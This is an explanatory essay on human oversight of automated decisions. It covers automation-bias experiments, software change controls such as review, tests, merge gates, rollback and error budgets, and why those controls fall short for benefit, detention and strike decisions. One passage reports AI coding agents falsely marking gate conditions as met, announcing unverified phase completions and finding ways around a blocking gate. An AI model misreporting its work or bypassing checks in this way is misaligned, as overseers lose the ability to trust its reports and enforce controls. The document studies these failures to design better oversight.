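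Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the control group scored 84.9 per cent, and doctors whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but the control group also had AI advice, without the errors. The trial therefore shows how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with no AI.

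An older experiment does include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them much more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were with no support. The harm from a decision support system therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

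Experience in the subject seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers also caught more silent defects than beginners (57 against 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

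In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security theme. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained soldiers.

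A reviewer can also fail to correct a system without deferring to it much. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, working either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

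Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases. This doesn't suggest blind obedience, since choosing at random between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, but the professionals resisted the discriminatory AI no more than the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and they overrode it in ways that suited their own preferences. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

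None of these experiments observed officials deciding real cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. Real reviewers do the work for years, know their files better than a volunteer knows a new programming task, and may fear the consequences of a mistake. They also probably see a far smaller share of wrong recommendations than the 30 per cent in the last 40 mammograms.

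### Why rare errors are harder to catch

That last difference matters because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, and Wolfe and other colleagues later found it in newly trained airport screeners. The effect occurs even without a machine recommendation, so it is separate from automation bias.

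*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When the students knew that only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. Some of these misses reflect a sensible response to the odds, since a doubtful image is more likely to be healthy when most images are. That miss rate is still a bad outcome if missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

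A majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than one student did, because when each person is usually wrong, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. An agency that adds a second and third reviewer and goes with the majority could have the same problem. It would do better to let any one reviewer block the decision, although this would cause more false alarms, and reviewers who make the same mistakes would still miss some cases.

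In the capacity example, detection might fall even if the reviewer kept all 20 minutes, because the share of wrong recommendations falls from 5 to 2 per cent. The table treats p and d as separate numbers, but improving the AI may reduce both. Naito cites a related calculation by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant takes more pay as an AI becomes more accurate.

Epping and colleagues also tested some remedies with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and users could take as long as they liked over each. Users got feedback on some images with known answers. When one in five of these feedback images also showed a cancerous cell, individual users missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

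A statistical correction worked better. The researchers asked users for a probability instead of a yes or no, used the images with known answers to measure how far off the estimates were, and adjusted the estimates for the other images accordingly. Combining nine people's corrected estimates cut the miss rate to about 9 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for nine yes-or-no answers, and raised false alarms only to about 3 per cent. But collecting nine judgements per case takes nine times as much reviewer time, so an overloaded office could do this only for a small number of decisions. It would also need cases whose answers it already knew.

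### Does human review make faulty systems look safe?

If people can't reliably catch an AI's errors, a rule that requires human review could do harm by giving false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who checks the output. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm, and the question of whether to use the system at all is neglected.

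The reviewer may get the blame instead. Naito recalls Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears responsibility for a system without real control over it.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that overseers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs, and that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. This is a serious objection to using review to raise average accuracy. It is a weaker objection when the reviewer's job is to stop a few disastrous decisions, because a reviewer who makes several small mistakes could still be worth having if they prevented one strike on the wrong building.

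The main reply to Green is that the evidence shows only that badly designed review fails, and that institutions can design it better. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, agree that oversight is only nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They propose that interfaces show the exact passages behind each claim, that operators justify important decisions in their own words, and that high-risk actions require independent verification. In the disability case, the screen could hide the recommendation until the reviewer had entered both dates of birth.

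The experiments partly support this reply. The correction for rare cancerous cells worked well, and programmers readily noticed faulty code when something on the screen exposed the fault. But the new interface for overseeing agents made people faster without making them more accurate, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A reasonable-sounding design can therefore fail, and an institution won't know until it tests the design on its own reviewers at their normal caseload.

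Green himself proposes something close to that. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and then win public approval through a democratic process. Better-designed review could pass such a test, so the two positions are less opposed than they look. They differ most over what happens when the evidence is missing. Most human-oversight rules let the agency proceed as long as it appoints a reviewer, but Green would make it wait until it had the evidence.

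## How software teams enforce their own rules

Software teams impose a small version of Green's wait many times a day by setting up their systems to block each code change until it meets certain conditions.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to fix the matching software that confused two women with the same name. A developer asks an AI coding agent to change the software so that it recommends stopping a payment only when the dates of birth match too. The developer's manager wants the fix running by Friday.

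### From a proposed change to a merge

A developer first opens a pull request, a proposal to add new code to the shared version of a program. Accepting the proposal is called merging.

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. A team can enforce it by setting its code-hosting platform to refuse any merge that a second person hasn't approved. The developer then can't merge alone, however urgent the fix is. A friend can still approve the change as a favour, and an administrator can usually switch the setting off. Financial firms in the EU have a legal reason to keep it on. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026) explains that the act requires separation of duties and detailed records when these firms change their systems.

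AI agents make it less clear who counts as the second person. If an agent writes the code and the developer who prompted it approves the result, only one person has looked at the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

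In peer review, a colleague reads the changed lines and comments on them. A careful one might ask what the matching software does when a payroll record has no date of birth. The platform can require an approval, but it can't make anyone read the change. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said that hurried authors "want an approval, they don't want a review."

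When developers in the survey picked the measures that had helped them most, their top choices were expecting authors to check their own work before submitting it and telling reviewers what the change was for. Some teams also block pull requests above a certain size. The survey answers are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures led reviewers to find more faults.

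Automated tests are more reliable when a team is in a hurry. A test is a small program that runs the new code on an example with a known answer. Here, one test could supply records for two women with the same name and different dates of birth, and fail if the software matched them. The platform blocks the merge until every required test passes, and the tests run the same way however rushed the team is. But the developer could weaken a test in the same pull request, unless the team requires somebody else to approve changes to tests. An administrator can also usually merge despite a failure. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and in this example nobody wrote one for a missing date of birth.

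A team can also turn some of its policies into executable checks. For example, the agency might require every case on a batch-approval list to show the date of birth from both records. A program can read the list's settings and block the merge if either field is missing, so developers don't have to remember a rule in a handbook. Anyone who can edit the check can still override the policy, so edits to the check also need a second approver.

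After the merge, an automated system builds the finished program and attaches a signed record of its origin, listing the source code and the machine that built it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. If the agency's servers reject unsigned programs, the developer can't avoid the earlier checks by copying their own build onto a server. Anyone who controls the key or can turn off signature verification can still avoid those checks. The signature also doesn't show that the program works.

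### Releasing the change and taking it back

The new version wrongly treats a missing date of birth as a match, so it still flags people who share a name with someone whose payroll record is incomplete.

A staged release limits the damage a fault can do by giving the new version to a small group first, such as one regional office, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Software can enforce the stages by stopping the expansion when errors rise. However, a manager who wants the fix everywhere by Friday may be able to shorten the stages. The stages also help only if the fault appears in something the team monitors. The team would notice a crash within minutes, but might not learn of a wrong match until a claimant complains.

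Rollback means restoring the earlier state after a change proves faulty. It works well under pressure because it is usually the quickest remedy. The engineer on duty can restore the old version without first finding the cause, so people in a hurry and cautious people both prefer it. Rollback is harder if the new version has already rewritten the data, and restoring the old matching software would not restore anyone's payments. A manager who has promised someone the new feature may also resist, which is a good reason to let the engineer on duty decide alone.

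An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees to allow in a software service before it stops new releases. For example, a team might promise that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 43.2 minutes of failure. If one bad release causes 30 minutes of failure, the team has 13.2 minutes left. Once those are gone, it releases only repairs until the service is back within its target.

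The team agrees on its error budget before anyone is in a hurry, which avoids an argument about caution on release day. The budget also changes the incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because careless work slows the team's later releases. An executive can still allow an exception or loosen the target. The budget counts only failures that the team can measure, and unavailability is much easier to measure than a wrong recommendation.

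### Peer review or an outside board

Many large organisations also require a change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the team, to approve each major change. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA (not the EU act with the same initials), argues against these boards. DORA found that outside approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. DORA recommends separating duties through peer review within the team instead.

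The boards' poor record is the background to this advice. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DZone's *Change Control Doesn't Work* quotes a finding by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered.

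Neither number proves that the boards were useless. Teams may have withdrawn their worst changes before the board met, and organisations with fragile systems may have set up boards because their changes kept failing. Still, DORA looked for a lower failure rate and didn't find one, which counts against the boards. A plausible reason is that board members were too far from the code to judge it. If so, the lesson is to change the reviewers rather than abandon review.

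DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) concludes that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025), who leads the programme, summarises the year's research as showing that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Harvey told TechTarget that the measured gains were "not a huge improvement". These results rest largely on surveys taken at one time, so they can't show what happens inside a company as it speeds up.

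### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to businesses, employs several hundred engineers, and put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

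Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. Their basic equation is

log(y) = α + β₁·Adopted + β₂·Post + ε

y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, and α is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, Post is 1 after the email, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. β₁ measures the change that comes with using AI, and β₂ measures the change across the company after the email.

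A stricter version replaces Post with a separate term for every month, so that it compares each new AI user with colleagues in the same month. In an invented example, a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 30 per cent and the colleagues' by 10 per cent, so the estimated effect of AI is the ratio, 1.3/1.1, or an increase of about 18 per cent. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months.

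The method assumes that, without AI, new users' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. New users' output was flat before they started, which supports the assumption, but it would fail if people tended to take up AI in the same month that they decided to work harder. The comparison group was 113 developers who supposedly never used AI, but 36 of them had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting those 36 as users made the estimated effect larger.

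The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little of this came from the email. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use, roughly doubling after nine months. The preferred estimate of the total effect is a factor of 1.46, and the rest of the increase came from changes across the whole company. Two alternative methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average effects of about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither was significant at the 5 per cent level.

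Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured whether the extra code was useful.

Review changed much more than one would expect from the target. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

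| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the email. Approvals without comment remained the same share of a much larger total, so the typical reviewer gave about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

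The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 at the end for every 100 before. By rough arithmetic, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, so people did more real reviewing. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

In terms of Naito's capacity condition, the company ran out of reviewer time and responded by sending fewer cases to people. Careful review did not get faster. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rush and at least about 73 hours in 2026. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites tracking data on more than 10,000 developers that show similar pressure on reviewers, with 98 per cent more merged pull requests and 91 per cent more review time.

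### Thinner review, or review that nobody needed

Review at this company seems to have become less thorough without anyone noticing, because the target didn't measure thoroughness. Evidence from the large software company that Newman and colleagues studied makes this more plausible. Of the developers who compared their work with the time before AI-written code, 47 per cent said that reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for them, and 19 per cent said it had become less common. More also felt pressure to review faster. Using AI to help with review was not associated with finding it easier to keep up.

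The other reading is that the company had not needed the reviews it dropped. Before the email, about half of its pull requests already got an approval without comment, and some of those reviewers presumably had nothing to add. If the lost reviews had been catching serious faults, developers should have had to undo more changes afterwards, but the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. After allowing for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a repair than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, although they were judging their own work.

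The first reading describes what He and colleagues observed directly, while the second relies on how often changes are undone, which is a weak measure of harm. A team undoes a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Security holes and code that nobody understands can go unnoticed for years. The share of changes undone also stayed stable while the total tripled, so the number undone roughly tripled too. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. To settle the matter, a company would have to choose at random which changes skip human review, then have experts look for faults in both groups.

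Review practices may also differ elsewhere. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Those projects had no common output target, which might explain the difference, but many other factors might also explain it.

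### Gates that the author cannot open

When a team's rule against merging your own code is only an agreement, a manager in a hurry can waive it in a conversation that leaves no record. If the code-hosting platform enforces the rule, the manager can still get around it, but someone else with administrator rights has to change a setting, and the platform can log the change.

The difference matters even more for AI agents, which may report that they have met a condition when they haven't. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method that divides AI-assisted programming into eight phases and uses a separate program to decide whether the agent may move to the next one. In early versions, the agent itself marked each condition as met. One phase required a table showing which parts of the design the agent had criticised. Agents marked this condition as met throughout the projects, but the table almost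 never existed.

Some conditions now require an actual file. The condition that tests have passed is stricter, because a separate process must have observed them passing, and the agent has no tool for writing that entry. An agent with access to the computer's files could still forge the record or produce a table full of nonsense. Moreira claims only that doing the work is now the easiest way through the gate. Rules for people in a hurry should have the same aim.

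A version for GitHub's Copilot assistant lacked the separate process because Copilot offered no way to run one at the time, so most of the enforcement did nothing. The agent announced that it had completed phases, and nothing could check whether it had. Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026. This is one uncontrolled observation by the method's inventor, though inventors rarely exaggerate their products' failures.

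Strict gates can also block work that should pass. In a later trial with twelve projects, the gate blocked four whose tests had passed, because it couldn't read their output. The agents found ways around the gate and disclosed them. People would probably do the same, and a team with a routine for bypassing a faulty gate can also use it when the gate is right. A team therefore needs to record incorrect blocks and fix their causes quickly.

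A gate outside the author's control may still be controlled by whoever wants more output. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Developers didn't have to bypass the gate, because the company that set the target could also change what the gate required. Even when the platform keeps hurried developers from breaking a rule, protecting that rule from the company's leaders takes someone who doesn't answer to them.

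### Turning failures into checks

Suppose a claimant complains that the new matching software flagged her because of a stranger's incomplete payroll record. The team rolls back the change and holds a blameless incident review, a meeting to reconstruct what happened without looking for someone to punish. The developer can then admit to approving the agent's code without thinking about missing dates, and the reviewer can admit to skimming it. This works only as long as managers don't punish people for what they admit. If managers fired one person after an honest account, everyone else would learn to say less. Managers can also defeat the review by agreeing to its recommendations but never giving the team time to carry them out.

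The most durable recommendation is usually a new check. Here the team would add a test in which the date of birth is missing, and every later change to the software would have to pass it, even if the developer making the change had never heard of the incident.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which one software engineering professor used AI agents to write 420,000 lines of code over 12 weeks for a system that makes documents accessible to disabled people. He read almost none of the code. When an agent made a mistake, he decided whether that kind of mistake would recur. If so, he either added a check to detect it or redesigned the system so that agents couldn't make it.

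He first asked a group of AI agents to check that the parts of the program stayed within their boundaries. As the program grew, these audits became expensive and gave inconsistent results. He then wrote down the boundaries in a form that ordinary software could read, and gradually replaced the agents with fixed checks. He also had the system give each agent the rules for its task before it started, which saved the time agents had spent breaking rules and repairing the damage.

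*Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same project, counted 208 changes that paired a repair with a check meant to catch the same mistake again. Checks caught six cases of one kind of mistake, in which the code had drifted from its written design, and no more were observed across the next 56 features. The paper also reviewed accounts from six companies, some of which kept people in charge of important decisions. At Docker, for instance, separate agents write and review code, but a human decides whether to merge it.

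This is encouraging, but it comes from one expert who had full authority over the project and helped write both papers. There was no similar project without the checks to compare it with, and the company accounts don't measure results. The mistake that stopped recurring was also one that a program can recognise with certainty. According to the first paper, failures will keep recurring where engineers are allowed to patch individual faults but not to change the controls. That seems likely but is untested.

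The checks were also a lot of work. By the end of the 12 weeks, the tests, documentation and other supporting material came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product. The professor set his own priorities, so he was free to spend time on this work. A developer whose manager counts only finished features would get no credit for the time spent building the same checks.

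## Why software practice is not enough when decisions kill or remove rights

Software teams developed their controls for products that they can fix quickly and that users can abandon. Two more invented cases, along with the benefit decision, can show how far those controls work elsewhere. In the first, an immigration office detains a man because software predicts that he will miss his hearing. In the second, an air force bombs a building because software identified it as a weapons store.

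### Undoing a decision

Rollback works only if the team can undo a bad change. Staged release requires less, but it still assumes that the first users can recover from a bad change. That is reasonable if the worst they can suffer is an afternoon without the service.

An agency can at least repay a claimant. A court can release a wrongly detained man after three weeks, but it can't give him the three weeks back, and he may have lost his job. If new targeting software leads to a mistaken strike on a building, restoring the old version does nothing for the people who were inside.

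*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that trust in a system should depend on what it can change and how hard those changes are to undo. The paper's examples are AI agents that run scientific computing, but the principle applies at least as well to a military strike.

An air force could introduce targeting software gradually by running it beside the existing process for several months without acting on its proposals, which engineers call shadow running. This would show where the two differ, but someone would still have to find out which was right.

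### Deciding what counts as correct

An automated test needs a known answer. The agency knows that two women with the same name and different dates of birth are different people, but it has no known answer for whether a claimant's back pain prevents her from working, because that is what the reviewer has to judge.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, from validation, which checks whether they specified the right system. One of its examples is a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have caught this.

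Detention decisions are even harder to check, because if the office detains the man, nobody can observe whether he would have come to his hearing. The office can check its predictions only against people it released, who are presumably the ones it considered least risky.

For the strike, a program can and should compare the coordinates with a list of hospitals and schools. But the list may be out of date, and no list can settle whether destroying the building is worth the lives of the people next door.

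Some advocates of engineering controls accept this limit. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, recommend making ethical requirements measurable where possible, but grant that AI systems "cannot be fully specified". McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, wants AI systems built so that every action must pass a check, but concedes that such a system would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

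### Hearing about failures

Staged releases, error budgets and incident reviews all depend on the team finding out that something went wrong. A wrong match can go undiscovered for months, and the results of a strike can be even harder to establish. The air force can see from above that the building is gone, but learning who was inside usually takes an investigation.

Feedback on detention decisions is lopsided as well as slow. The office records a failure when a man it released disappears, but records nothing when it detains a man who would have come to his hearing. An office that adjusted its software after every recorded failure would detain more and more people.

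An institution can also receive a warning and not fix the problem. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed in the run that followed.

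Software companies also learn from customers who complain or leave. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company sets reliability targets, lists users' expectations and competitors' reliability among the things to consider. A benefit claimant can complain but can't take her case to a rival agency. The detained man probably needs a lawyer to complain effectively, and the people killed in the building can't complain at all. The software's users are officials, not the people it harms, and those officials may be happy with a system that closes files quickly.

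### A thousand errors in a million decisions

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, works through Google's arithmetic for an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and its target is 99.9 per cent success, its error budget is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 errors

A player whose request fails can try again. If failures were random and independent, the chance of failing twice in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. With one retry, only about one request in the four weeks would still fail.

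If the benefits agency decides a million people's cases with the same accuracy, it will get 1,000 of them wrong. Running the software again doesn't help, because it will find the same two women with the same name and give the same answer. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic and recur until somebody changes their cause. Here they would also keep affecting the same sort of people, such as those with common names.

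Teams are also expected to use the budget. Google treats a reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because a team that far exceeds its target could have used the time to add features. If the game has had only 400 errors, its developers can take more risks with the other 600. In the benefits agency, managers could respond to a count of 400 wrongful stops by loosening the matching rule to close files faster, because the budget would still allow wrongful stops for 600 more people.

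Under Thurgood's policy, the team must hold an incident review if a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, or 200 errors here. If an audit found forty people whose payments had stopped because of someone else's wages, that would use only 4 per cent, so nobody would have to investigate.

Google also calculates whether greater reliability is worth paying for. If a service earns $1 million, raising its success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth $1 million × 0.0009, or $900, so the company should make the improvement only if it costs less. The same improvement at the benefits agency would spare 900 people. If each would otherwise have gone without $1,000, claimants gain $900,000, but the agency's accounts show only the cost of the improvement and the extra benefits it pays.

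Counting errors also ignores how long each one lasts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. In an error budget, wrongly stopping someone's payments counts as one error whether the agency restores them the next morning or never does.

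Copying Google's error budget into an institution whose failures are mostly serious would be a mistake, but this is not a criticism of how Google runs its own services. Google doesn't treat every failure as acceptable. It could tolerate profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, but it would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down if a fault showed one user's private contacts to another. It also notes that safety-critical systems usually have their risk tolerance built into the definition of the product.

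### Who pays for the mistake

A company that sets an error budget loses revenue if its product keeps breaking, whereas a benefits agency saves money when it wrongly stops a payment. An immigration office has to pay for detention, but an official who releases someone who then disappears will have to answer for it, while one who detains someone unnecessarily probably won't. An air force that bombs the wrong target wastes a bomb and may lose the support of allies or local people, so it has some reason to avoid mistakes, but the victims' families bear the worst of the loss.

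Even the risk of a large loss may not be enough to make an organisation maintain its safety practices. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities when it added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid this, but the savings were immediate and the crashes were only a possibility. DeBardeleben similarly argues that legal liability comes after the harm unless the organisation has turned it into checks that operate beforehand.

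| Software teams assume that | Controls that depend on it | Benefit decision | Detention | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can undo a bad change | Rollback, staged release | Partly: arrears, but not a lost home | Partly: release, but not lost time | No |
| A test can define the right answer | Automated tests, policy checks | For identity and dates, but not ability to work | For identity and time limits, but not future conduct | For protected sites, but not proportionality |
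| Failures show up quickly and reach the team | Staged release, error budget, incident review | Often months late | Rarely, if the detention was unnecessary | Usually only after an investigation |
| People who suffer a failure can complain or leave | Monitoring, reliability targets | Complain, but not leave | Complain with help, but not leave | Neither, for the dead |
| They may trade some failures for speed | Error budget | No | No | No |
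| Their organisation loses when the product fails | Error budget, incident review | Hardly: wrongful stops save money | Weakly: wrongful releases attract more blame | Partly: wasted weapons, lost support |

### Why each case needs its own reasons

The law judges these decisions one at a time, which justifies ruling out any increase in failures in exchange for speed, even though this may seem too strict when every institution makes mistakes and most are short of time.

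*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law requires attackers, in each attack, to distinguish military objectives from civilians, act proportionately, and take feasible precautions. An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose two strikes are each likely to kill two civilians, but one would destroy a missile launcher that is about to fire on a town and the other an empty truck. The first strike may well be lawful, while the second almost certainly isn't. Because the law applies to each attack, an air force can't defend the strike on the truck by citing its previous 999 lawful strikes.

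Armed forces do use numbers for civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models choose targets, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from a US military concept called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. The value applies to the harm expected from a particular attack, so it is only a little like an error budget. Staying below it doesn't make an attack proportionate, and a commander whose last strike killed fewer civilians than expected can't add the difference to the next strike's threshold.

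Someone could also try to write a test for proportionality. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human operator and an AI agent assess an attack together, and a model combines their expertise, trust and workload into a score over time. The score was positive for only 44 per cent of the mission, which failed the model's criterion for legal sufficiency, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack. That result seems sensible, but the score depends on the value somebody gave to a civilian's life relative to the mission, and the simulation can't show that they chose it correctly.

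Decisions about rights have a similar requirement. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, anyone who is arrested is entitled to know why and to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, and that whoever decided the case should state the reasons and the evidence. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, but under the procedure it approved, the agency first told recipients why it proposed to stop their payments and let them reply.

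An agency cannot justify stopping a particular woman's benefit by saying that its software is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If it sent a million letters stopping people's benefits, it could give that same reason in every one, including the 1,000 that were wrong. If her letter instead names the employer who supposedly paid her, she can show that the wages belong to someone else.

Evidence about a person's own case gives her something to dispute, even though all evidence is a matter of probability and payroll records and witnesses are sometimes wrong. She can't dispute the software's average accuracy, because it may well be exactly what the agency claims.

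An agency in a hurry could nominally meet a requirement to explain each decision by having a language model write fluent explanations. An explanation would protect the claimant only if someone had looked at the evidence and could have decided the other way.

### Software that already controls lethal hazards

Aircraft, cars and power stations depend on software whose failure can kill people, and engineers have had strict rules for such software for decades. If those rules work, it seems odd to claim that software practice can't handle lethal decisions.

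Khlaaf describes how safety engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide how much risk is tolerable. If the risk is too high, they add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and limit how often it may fail when needed. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and its counterparts for aircraft and cars require more rigorous development methods where the consequences of failure are worse.

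The aviation software standard, DO-178C, has five levels of strictness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at the top level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that doesn't trace to a requirement counts against certification even if it works. The evidence must also pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

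According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure in software certified under this family of standards. A critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't show that a function meets this limit by testing an aircraft until it fails. They rely largely on how they design and check the software.

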